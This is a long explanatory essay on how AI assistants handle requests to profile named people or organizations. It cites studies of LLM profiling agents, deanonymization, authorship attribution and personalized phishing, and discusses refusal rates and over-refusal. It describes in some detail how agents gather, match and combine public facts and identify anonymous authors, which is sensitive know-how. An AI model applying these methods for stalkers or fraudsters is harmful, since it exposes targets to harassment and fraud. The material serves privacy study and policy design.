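# How AI assistants should handle requests to profile a specific person or organization

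## What a profile request is and why its purpose is hard to see

An AI assistant with web search can gather what is online about a person or organization into a single answer. People want these answers for ordinary reasons, such as checking a landlord before signing a lease or seeing what a future employer will find about them. Fraudsters and stalkers want such answers too. Companies that build assistants therefore need a policy for these requests that works even though the assistant can rarely tell who is asking.

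In a *profile request*, a person (the *requester*) asks an assistant to gather facts about one named person or organization (the *target*) into a single answer. In a *self-audit*, the target or someone acting for it requests the profile in order to learn what outsiders can find. *Reconnaissance* is the gathering of facts about a target before an attack on it, which may be a fraud, a harassment campaign or a computer intrusion. A self-audit and reconnaissance can involve the same searches and produce the same document, but they differ in who the requester is and what the requester does next.

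A single lookup is easier to judge than a profile. "Who runs this clinic?" has one answer, which the clinic probably prints on its own website. OpenAI (2025) gives a similar case in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email, the assistant should give the office's details, and OpenAI counts a refusal on privacy grounds as an error. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the assistant should decline. In both cases the assistant judges one fact on its own merits. Each fact in a profile might pass as a lookup, but together the facts reveal more than any of them does alone.

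Editing a document that the requester already holds is not profiling. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with only the names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI says the assistant should comply because the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds very little risk, and many other tools could do the job. The permission covers only what the user puts into the conversation. It does not cover a link or a title, since the assistant would then have to fetch the contents itself. Nor does it cover finding out who belongs on a list, which is profiling.

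These cases come from an older edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two and found that they were similar in philosophy and practice, but that the new one put more emphasis on private personal information as a reason for the rules that users cannot override.

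### How an assistant builds a profile

Two papers describe the process in enough detail to follow. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents IcebergExplorer, a program that directs a language model to profile people from public pages. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* (Lin, Pi and colleagues) presents a comparable system and reports tests of it from February 2026. Both research groups profiled only people who had agreed to it. An ordinary assistant with web search follows roughly the same steps but is less persistent.

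To start a profile, Chen and colleagues gave their program only a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. The model wrote search queries from those two facts, then used the results of each round to write new ones. If the results showed that someone had studied computer science, for instance, the model might search for an account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

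A search returns far more pages than a model can practically read, so the model first scored the short preview of each result on how closely it related to the target, how much it would add to the profile, and whether the page looked likely to lead to something valuable. The program then opened the pages that scored well, extracted the passages and pictures about the target, and queued any links it found there for the next round.

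Then the system has to match the pages to the right person, since other people have the same name. Lin and colleagues supplied only a name, which makes this harder. Their system kept a reference record of the person it was looking for and compared later finds against it. A cleanup stage then merged different spellings of the same person or employer and chose between conflicting values. With this stage, 18% of the fields in the finished profiles contained contradictions, compared with 42% without it, and 81% of the claims were correct, compared with 67%. These errors can also harm the target, if a stranger's employer or court case ends up under the target's name. The process can sometimes work even without a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used an agent with web search to identify the owners of profiles whose names had been removed, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile.

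Inference adds facts that do not appear on any page. One of Chen and colleagues' volunteers had a public account for sharing hobbies, with many posts about cafés and restaurants. The program used the times and places attached to the posts to infer the volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed that these were accurate.

Last, the model writes up what it has. In representative cases, Lin and colleagues' reports were about 24 pages long and cited sources for many of their claims.

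Chen and colleagues tested IcebergExplorer on 30 first authors from a computer science conference. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found 70 facts in about five minutes. Human experts took about 18 minutes each and found only 15 facts, all of them correct. Lin and colleagues' system was less accurate than a human analyst (81% against 95%) and recovered fewer of the known facts (73% against 93%), but it took an hour and a half, while the analyst took more than four hours.

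The starting point may explain part of the gap, since a name with a university attached is much easier to trace than a name alone. Both groups also worked mostly with people who have long public records, especially academics, so the same search would probably find less about someone with a shorter record. The same steps should work on a company's website and its employees' public pages, but neither group profiled an organization, so the studies do not measure how well.

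### Mara and Harbour Dental

Mara, a freelance translator who keeps a blog, and Harbour Dental, a clinic with 40 staff, are invented targets. An assistant receives four requests about them, and each could come from an honest sender or a hostile one.

| Request | An honest sender | A hostile sender |
|---|---|---|
| Collect Mara's public writing | A publisher choosing a translator for a novel | A fraudster who wants to write to her clients in her style |
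| Chart Harbour Dental's staff and who approves payments | The clinic's manager, checking what outsiders can learn | A fraudster preparing a false invoice |
| Work out Mara's weekly schedule | Mara, worried that her blog gives away when she is out | A former partner who is stalking her |
| Summarize Harbour Dental's finances | A supplier deciding whether to sell to the clinic on credit | An extortionist deciding how much to demand |

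Mara and the clinic's manager are doing self-audits. The publisher and the supplier are third parties. They do not have the target's permission, and it is not obvious that they need it, since people do not normally ask a translator for permission before reading her blog.

In every row, the two senders can type exactly the same words. The phrase "my schedule" doesn't reliably identify Mara, because the stalker can write it, and she has good reason to use her own name and ask as a stranger would if she wants to see what a stranger would get. An account name or a remark earlier in the conversation may hint at who is asking, but the requester usually supplied those as well.

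Real security tools show the same overlap. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) presents a defence against whaling, email fraud aimed at senior or prominent people. The model is instructed to produce a "Personalized Vulnerability Profile" of "a given target person", including themes that an email to that person could naturally mention. The purpose is protective, but an attacker could copy the instructions and have a decent plan for the email. Chen and colleagues describe IcebergExplorer both as a simulated attacker and as a tool for people to audit themselves, and it needs no changes to switch between the two uses.

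A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Suppose the assistant begins with some odds that a request of a given kind is hostile. On reading the message, it should multiply those odds by a ratio:

*probability that a hostile requester writes these words ÷ probability that an honest requester writes them*

If the message reads "find out when Mara is alone so that I can frighten her", the ratio is very large and the assistant should refuse. For the four requests in the table, the ratio is close to one, so the odds barely change. Attackers choose their own words and have an incentive to keep the ratio near one.

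The starting odds that a request is legitimate vary from row to row. Suppliers and lenders look into companies' finances all the time, while few strangers have a good reason to know where a private person will be on Thursday evening, so an assistant can fairly be warier of the schedule request. But those odds apply to schedule requests in general, and an assistant can't tell from them whether a particular request comes from Mara or from the man who is stalking her.

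### Why one answer for everyone fails

If a company gave up on telling requesters apart and had its assistant answer every profile request from public sources, the stalker would have Mara's schedule within minutes. The facts being public justifies this less than it seems to, because putting them together used to be tedious. Someone had to spend an evening reading two years of blog posts, and that effort protected Mara from anyone who was not very determined.

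Refusing every profile request also does harm, because it denies useful information to people with legitimate purposes. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one in 200 people who ask for a clinic's payment chart is a fraudster. A blanket refusal turns away 199 other people to stop that one. Chen and colleagues ran a second trial with 30 volunteers of varied occupations and ages, and three quarters of them found information that someone had published without their consent. Several then used the program's reports to file erasure requests, and the researchers report that the original pages and their copies came down.

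A fraudster whom an assistant refuses may be able to get the profile from another system. Lin and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research for profiles of consenting people, and told the assistants about the consent. The assistants often refused, though the researchers give no counts. The researchers' own system, built on rented Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the profiles.

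Chen and colleagues did count refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request when they used it through its deep-research product, none when they used it with ordinary web search and reasoning, and 3% inside IcebergExplorer, which breaks the job into small steps. The model and the kind of target, a researcher who had consented, were the same in all three setups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models in that test are now old, and current assistants may refuse different requests, but these results offer little evidence that the models refused more often when a request was more dangerous.

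Refusals do stop some attackers. A jealous former partner is less likely than a criminal gang to build software or try other models until one complies, so a blanket refusal is easier to justify for Mara's schedule than for the clinic's accounts.

OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example in which a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as a violation, along with an answer in which the assistant sets out to scrape names from professional networking sites, guess email addresses and look up homes in property records. The answer it approves withholds the private details and suggests another way to start the conversation with Acme. This example is easy because hardly any honest partner needs a stranger's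 credit card number. A request for only the names of the staff and the person who approves payments is harder to judge, because it contains much less that the assistant should clearly withhold.

Designers can use three methods, alone or together, to handle the requests in between. *Purpose elicitation* means asking what the profile is for and taking the reply into account when answering. *Ownership verification* means checking, with evidence beyond the requester's word, that the requester is the target or has the target's permission. An *output limit* restricts what an answer may contain for every requester, so it doesn't require knowing who is asking.

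## How collecting public facts can harm the person they describe

Suppose that over two years, Mara's blog has mentioned a choir on Tuesday evenings, a regular Thursday train to another city, and a neighbour who takes the dog whenever Mara is away overnight. She had no reason to worry about any of these posts when she wrote them, but someone who reads them together can work out when her flat is empty.

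The argument that this puts her in danger, although she published every word herself, has four premises:

1. Facts about a person are scattered, and joining them takes time and skill.
2. That effort protects people, because most of those who might misuse the facts never make it.
3. An AI assistant can do the joining quickly and cheaply.
4. The joined profile lets someone do things that no single fact would have allowed.

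If all four are true, an assistant can endanger Mara without revealing any secrets. Whether it also wrongs her, even if nobody acts on the profile, is a separate question that depends on what she can fairly expect of other people when she publishes something.

### Effort as protection

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court recognized that people have more privacy when records about them take effort to collect. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the rap sheet (the list of arrests, charges and convictions) of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that Medico had no privacy interest in events already on the public record. All nine justices sided with the government. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that records scattered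 among courthouses, county archives and police stations differ vastly from "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He called the protection that comes from scattered records *practical obscurity*.

The ruling is narrower than the phrase suggests, because it interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request US government records. It puts no duty on a company or private person who compiles public facts. The Court also declined to consider who was asking for the rap sheet or why, since the Act gives everyone the same right of access. However, the FBI already let people obtain their own rap sheets, so Medico could have obtained the document the journalist was denied.

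Harbour Dental could not use the same exemption, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that the "personal privacy" it protects does not extend to corporations. A chart of the clinic's staff can still expose the clinic to fraud, and the employees listed have their own privacy interests.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) connects practical obscurity with the "mosaic theory" that American judges have applied to police surveillance. Under this theory, long-term tracking of a person's movements counts as a search that the Fourth Amendment restricts, even if any passer-by could have observed each movement.

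These courts assumed that effort protects people. That protection is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that people didn't bother to make. Phishing, the sending of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, provides some indirect evidence. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that emails tailored to their recipients make up only 0.1% of phishing but are involved in 66% of data breaches. If tailored emails work so well, criminals should be sending many more of them, and the most likely reason they haven't is the work of researching each recipient. This is only an inference from a vendor's estimate, and criminals may also save tailored emails for the most valuable targets.

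### New facts from old ones

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argued in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) that aggregation is a harm in its own right, separate from collecting facts and from disclosing them. People expect others to know a few facts about them, but those facts combined can reveal things they never expected anyone to learn. Solove also pointed out that a compiled record can mislead, because it takes some facts out of context and omits others. If a profile of Mara consisted of an old dispute with a client, a post about exhaustion and a gap in her list of translations, each item could be true and a publisher who meant her no harm could still get the wrong idea of her.

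Chen and colleagues, whose IcebergExplorer program the previous section described, sort facts into three tiers by how much work it takes to get them.

*Direct identifiable information* appears outright on some page, so a keyword search will find it. Names, email addresses and phone numbers are typical.

*Contextually inferred information* is what a reader can work out from a page that doesn't state it. In one example, a blogger complains about waiting for a hook turn on the commute and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Drivers make hook turns in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990. From these clues, a language model can infer that the blogger is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

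*Aggregated mosaic information* is information that someone can learn only by combining sources. Chen and colleagues imagine a student who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out and calls it a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city. That city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent can identify the student by searching that list for a first author from that university.

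Mara's business email address belongs to the first of these tiers. A single post about the dog might imply that she lives alone. A reader can work out when her flat is empty only by combining several posts, and those hours are the most useful information in the profile to a stalker.

The commute and family home that IcebergExplorer inferred for one volunteer, described in the previous section, also belong to this last tier. The tool combined a cluster of posts at cafés around a workplace in one city with a run of weekend posts from another, and no single post revealed either fact. The result shocked the volunteer.

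Paleka and colleagues' volunteers had similar surprises. The agent worked out the dates of one man's relationships precisely enough to show that two of them overlapped, which exposed an affair. It found another man's home address from his short email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. A woman was surprised that the agent had identified her father, since neither had ever written publicly about being related.

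### How far the cost has fallen

In Chen and colleagues' main test, IcebergExplorer running on Gemini 2.5 Pro found about six times as many facts as the human experts, who were three doctoral students in computer science. The test therefore does not show how a professional investigator would have done.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the program was over 90% accurate, finished within ten minutes and cost under $3. Their results table supports each of these figures, but for different models. They calculated the $3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes on average, slightly longer than the students. GPT-4o took about five minutes and was 92% accurate, but it refused 30% of the time. GPT-4.1 found the most facts, about 101 per person, but it took thirteen and a half minutes and a fifth of the facts were wrong.

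The researchers also recorded how often each model refused when used through different products. A dash means they reported no figure for that combination.

| Model | No web access | Web search | Search and reasoning | Deep research | IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
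| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Without web access, three of the five models refused at least 70% of the requests. Those refusals protected hardly anyone, because when the models answered, they gave three to eight facts per person and almost all were wrong. None of the models tested refused when they had ordinary web search, even though their answers could then be more useful to a stalker. Refusals reappeared in Gemini's deep-research product and, less often, inside IcebergExplorer.

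In the second study, the 30 volunteers checked every item about themselves. IcebergExplorer, now running on GPT-4.1, did not refuse to profile any of them and took about six minutes per person. It found an average of 68 valid facts per volunteer, and the volunteers judged 92% of its facts correct. It did worse with pictures and got 60% of them right. Four in five volunteers approved of the audit, but all of them said the information was out of their control.

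The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. In a newer study, published on 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues asked an agent and professional investigators intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. The agent matched the investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "AI can already dox everyone", reports costs of $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

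The same agent also wrote full dossiers on about 140 people. These cost more, about $100 each, and averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. According to 爱范儿, 89 volunteers read theirs to the end and rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues report that the volunteers guessed an investigator would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work. By that estimate, the agent cost a little over $3 for each hour of human work.

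Of the readers, 27% thought their dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The share in the general population may be higher, because people with something dangerous to hide were probably less willing to take part. However, these volunteers were judging potential harm rather than reporting actual harm, and none of them had an enemy reading their dossier.

### From profile to attack

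Czybik and colleagues tested whether personal facts make phishing more effective. They started with the email addresses of 7,700 participants, searched the web for information about each person, and had a language model use it to write a phishing email. Almost three times as many people clicked on these as on generic phishing emails. This was true whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so the higher click rate came from the personal facts, not the model's prose. Personalising an email cost about three cents.

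A click falls short of a theft. But writing the emails took far less information than a full dossier, which makes the finding more worrying because even a thin profile is useful.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a milder setting. They used their volunteers' profiles to write job offers, product recommendations and headlines, mixed these with versions based on less information, and asked the volunteers to pick the most appealing without knowing which were which. The profile-based versions won 87% to 90% of the votes against versions based on no personal knowledge, and between 70% and 80% against versions based on what a model with search and reasoning had found.

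Some people already build profiles to hurt their targets. In August 2026, news emerged of automated tools for doxing, which means exposing someone's identity or private details, usually so that others can harass them. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Doxing at the push of a button, with no experience"), described at least three such tools, which users of the imageboard Soyjak.party had built since October 2025. One developer advertised a fully autonomous agent and had instructed its language model to act as a private detective. Finished reports on at least four private individuals had appeared on the board.

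Antipov's story came from an investigation published in July by Open Measures, a company that sells monitoring of fringe websites to security teams. *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*, the company's own summary from September, says the tools drew on databases of stolen account information. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about public facts than the headline implies. It still shows that people can cause harm by joining fragments, because the board's users combined old birthdays, relatives' names and approximate locations to identify new targets and attack them. Open Measures found that the practice was still mostly confined to Soyjak.party, though Antipov mentions traces on another forum and on Discord.

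The tools also make mistakes. Users of the board warned one another that the models could mix up different people or invent details. Inaccurate tools can still be dangerous, because a wrong address could lead harassers to a stranger's home.

### Contextual integrity

Compiling facts about a person can wrong them as well as endanger them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. For example, patients expect a doctor to share their medical information with a specialist but not with an employer. Calling information "public" or "private" therefore doesn't settle whether sharing it violates privacy.

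Five parameters describe a flow of information: the *subject*, whom the information is about; the *sender*; the *recipient*; the *type* of information; and the *transmission principle*, the terms on which it passes from sender to recipient. Here they are for Mara's blog and for two requests an assistant might receive.

| Parameter | Mara's blog | A publisher collects her writing | A stalker requests her schedule |
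|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| Sender | Mara | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | Her readers | A possible client | A former partner |
| Type | Posts about her work and days | Her published prose | Her movements through the week |
| Transmission principle | Anyone may read what she chooses to post | She publishes partly to attract clients | Someone assembles it without her knowledge |

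A change in any parameter is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove a violation. Nissenbaum then asks whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting and how it affects the people in it. The publisher's request passes easily because, although it changes the sender, a translator who blogs about her work wants publishers to read it. The stalker's request changes nearly every parameter and turns posts that Mara wrote for readers into a guide to finding her alone. If Mara asks for the schedule herself, she is both subject and recipient, and it is hard to see whom the assistant would wrong by answering.

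The theory gives sensible results here partly because the table lists the recipient. An assistant usually does not know who the recipient is, but it can see the type of information in the answer and can often tell whether the target published something for this sort of use.

Contextual integrity also depends on shared norms, and people may not have settled on any for AI profiling yet. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about six situations, including work, dating, online gaming and life among neighbours. In every situation, participants considered inferred information more invasive than directly stated facts, and aggregated information the most invasive. When asked whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data is invading that person's privacy, they gave answers across the whole scale, from 1 ("not an invasion") to 7 ("very severe invasion").

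Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people object to the results of aggregation but are unsure whether using public data is illegitimate. A simpler possibility is that participants imagined different motives, because the question did not say what the stranger wanted. One may have pictured a recruiter and another a stalker. The sample was also narrow, since the researchers recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, and about seven in ten participants were men.

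The participants' ratings of different kinds of information are a poor guide to danger. Health and finances both averaged 7.0 out of 7, and location 6.9. Hobbies, daily activities and travel scored only 4.8, and accomplishments 3.1. But a stalker would use daily activities to work out Mara's schedule, and a phishing email could easily open by mentioning an award or a recent publication. A policy that protected only the facts people consider sensitive would leave out much of the information used for stalking and phishing.

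### Objections

Many public facts, including Mara's essays, can be repeated without hurting anyone. But nobody has published her schedule. Someone has to infer it from her posts, and the inference is not public just because each post was. People also don't control everything that others publish about them, as Chen and colleagues' volunteers discovered.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made a more serious version of the objection in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000). He argued that a right to control information about yourself is in effect a right to stop other people from speaking about you. Volokh was concerned with laws, and a company that limits what its own assistant compiles isn't silencing anyone. Still, reporters combine scattered facts to expose corruption, and tenants do it to avoid bad landlords. The aggregation argument supports caution about profiles that would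 help someone harm the target, a much smaller class than profiles in general, and gives no reason to stop these reporters and tenants.

A search engine returns pages and leaves someone to read them, discard the namesakes and draw the inferences, whereas an AI agent can do all of this itself. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with ordinary web search found about eight facts per person, 71% of them correct. The same model inside IcebergExplorer found 70, 92% of them correct. The further objection that search engines have done the same thing for decades was therefore fairly sound for an ordinary assistant of that generation, but is much less sound for an agent that can replace a professional investigator.

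The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, has recognized that search engines can harm the people whose names are searched. In 2014 it ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from the results for his name, though the newspaper could keep the notice online. The court was concerned that anyone who typed in the name would get an overview of the man's life that they could otherwise have assembled only with great difficulty, if at all.

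A single lookup of someone's home address can harm them without any aggregation, even when an assistant adds little to a search engine. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, cites a test by the technology blog Futurism in which the chatbot Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts could be as simple as a name followed by the word "address". Data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, already offer many such addresses in the United States, so the chatbot mainly saved its users a visit to a broker's site.

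The last objection is that a determined attacker will manage anyway. Some will, but cost affects how many people are worth attacking. For someone who is after money, an attack pays only if

*probability of success × gain from success > cost of the attack*

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If research on a target costs $300, the attacker needs to expect more than $30,000 from a success to make a profit. Paleka and colleagues' agent cost $16 per target, which lowers that threshold to $1,600. A freelance translator's savings may well lie between those two amounts. Czybik and colleagues' cost of three cents lowers the threshold to $3, and almost everyone with a bank account has more than that.

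Stalkers also have limited time and skill, though they do not calculate this way. A former partner who would never spend 30 hours on an investigation might type a one-sentence request to an assistant on a bad night.

The objection is strongest where attackers share their work. On Soyjak.party, a few users built tools that everyone else could use, so the effort that once deterred each harasser can now deter only the people who build the tools. An assistant's refusal does little to stop people who already have such a tool. It also does little to protect the head of a large company, whom it was worth paying an investigator $300 to look into before assistants existed. It does more to protect people like Mara, whom hardly anyone would have paid an investigator to find.

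## What writing samples, staff charts, schedules and finances are used for

The harm a profile can do depends on what it contains. Someone could use Mara's blog to list her essays or the hours when her flat is empty, but only the list of hours would help a burglar.

A self-audit also requires less information than an attack. Mara already knows where she goes on Thursdays, and Harbour Dental's manager already knows who approves the clinic's payments. They want to find out what an outsider could learn, and from which pages. An attacker needs the facts themselves. An assistant can therefore help with a self-audit by giving an answer that would not help an attacker much, such as a list of posts to take down.

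### Writing samples

A publisher wants Mara's writing in order to read it, and her essays are already on her website, so an assistant that collects them adds little. Attackers may instead use writing samples to find out who is behind an anonymous account or to send messages that seem to come from the target.

Suppose Mara also posts under a pseudonym on a forum for people who have left violent partners. To check her own privacy, she would ask an assistant whether anyone could connect those posts to her. Her former partner would paste the same posts into an assistant and ask who wrote them.

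*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives a good idea of his chances. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An agent then searched the web for the person each summary described. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest.

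It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the search engine, so the researchers also built a system with separate steps. They used it to find people's Hacker News accounts from their LinkedIn profiles:

1. A language model writes a short biography from each account's posts.
2. Software turns the biographies into lists of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
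3. A model reads those 100 biographies and chooses one or none.
4. A stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score, and the system reports only the matches that score above a threshold.

The researchers looked for 987 people among about 89,000 accounts. The system found 45% of them when the threshold was set so that 99% of reported matches were right. The first two steps alone found 4%, and an older statistical method that other researchers devised for Netflix film ratings found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model read and compare the candidates, which would take a human investigator hours.

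These figures probably overstate the danger to someone careful, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding. The researchers also tested their agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It identified nine of the scientists, as far as the researchers could establish by hand. People who post more are easier to find. When the researchers matched film fans across Reddit forums, they found 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct.

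In most of these tests, the right person was somewhere in the pool. An attacker who tries anonymous accounts at random will often search a pool that doesn't contain the owner, and the share of correct names then falls:

*share of names that are right = m × r ÷ (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)*

Here *m* is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. For those accounts, *r* is the chance of naming the owner and *w* the chance of naming someone else. For all other accounts, *f* is the chance of naming anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 45% and that *w* and *f* are 1% each. Then 98% of the names are right if every owner is in the pool, 82% if one in ten is, and only 31% if one in a hundred is. The attacker can reduce these errors by demanding more confidence before accepting a name. The researchers found that a version of their system could still identify about 9% of the users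 who were in the pool, at 90% accuracy, when only one account in 10,000 had a match. Mara's former partner has a much easier task, because he already suspects her.

Newer models can sometimes identify an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of suspects or other samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended heavily on how much the person had written. It was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of the time for users with none.

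Language models are much better than people at identifying who wrote a text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models correctly identified who wrote scientific texts 42% of the time, while human researchers did so 11% of the time under the same conditions.

The subject of a text can reveal its author as easily as the style. Desai and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles and abstracts of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two people who worked on each problem. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. With the full text, the model named an author of 76%. The most dangerous details in Mara's forum posts are therefore likely to be her town, her profession and the month she left, rather than her punctuation. Rewording the posts with AI would help only partly, as it lowered Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments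 from 17% to 10%.

Several writers have tested whether AI can identify them from their writing. The journalist Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her from unpublished drafts and from text she had written in high school. The blogger Stevens repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* and was alarmed that it worked on someone with such a small following. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that it also worked for one of the outlet's journalists with a passage from his 2019 book, though this is a weaker test because a model may have memorized a published book. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

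Such an audit can overstate or understate the risk. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the email address on the user's account while attributing a text by the account's owner. If Mara runs the test from an account in her own name, the model may name her only because of the account details. If it doesn't name her, she may still not be safe, because her former partner has only one candidate to check. Claude Fable 5.2's success on the conference reviews rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers.

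Assistants currently do little to distinguish an audit from an attack. The two Claude models refused more often than any other model in Desai and colleagues' test, but still on fewer than 2% of the texts.

Imitating an ordinary writer seems to be harder than recognizing a prolific one. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models about 2,100 words by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a new review on a different topic in the same style. They scored the results with software that measures stylistic similarity, and most models fell short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely because it copied from the samples. Its reviews overlapped with them by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 among a human author's own reviews. Reviewers with a consistent style were easier to imitate, but an unusual style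 made no reliable difference. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure for the older GPT-4o.

Both tests were demanding, because a client reading an email on a phone is easier to fool than forensic software. An impersonator may not need samples if the target has written a lot online. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum and asked for two comments in that user's style. The model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the right user for 45% of the 166 users whom it said it knew and could recognize from real comments. Nobody tested whether human readers would have agreed.

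Impersonation with AI has also happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation that the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators cloned an activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice the impersonation. The case shows that attackers do this, but not how often, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report and sees only what people do with its own products.

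The activist's style would have been much less useful to the operators without his contacts. Similarly, a fraudster who wants to write to Mara's clients could learn how she writes from her essays, but he would also need to know who her clients are and what she is translating for them. A client who is expecting an invoice from her may not look closely at the prose.

### Staff structure

A fraudster with a chart of Harbour Dental's staff knows whom to write to and whom to impersonate. Many honest people want part of the same chart. A patient with a complaint wants to know who runs the clinic, and a sales representative wants to know who buys the equipment. The manager is doing a self-audit to find out whether an outsider could work out how the clinic pays its bills. If so, the clinic could require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

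Between 2013 and 2015, the Lithuanian fraudster Evaldas Rimasauskas took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook without using AI. He posed as a hardware manufacturer that supplied both companies. According to US prosecutors, he and his accomplices emailed employees who regularly handled multimillion-dollar payments to the real manufacturer. To do this, they needed to know who the supplier was and who paid it.

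*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes an early test of whether AI could take over both the research and the writing for phishing emails. The researchers' tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote an email from it. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and comprehensive. Of the recipients, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56% for emails that a human and the AI produced together, and 12% in the control group.

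That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It had only 101 participants in four groups, used models that are long out of date, and could not show whether people responded to the personal facts or to better writing. Czybik and colleagues' later, much larger test suggests that the personal facts matter, though the effect was smaller. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites another large study, closer to the clinic's situation. Among 9,000 people at a university, AI-written phishing emails that came from inside the organization worked as well as emails written by communications professionals.

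None of these experiments compared emails written with and without a staff chart, so the case for treating the chart as dangerous relies more on real frauds than on a measured effect.

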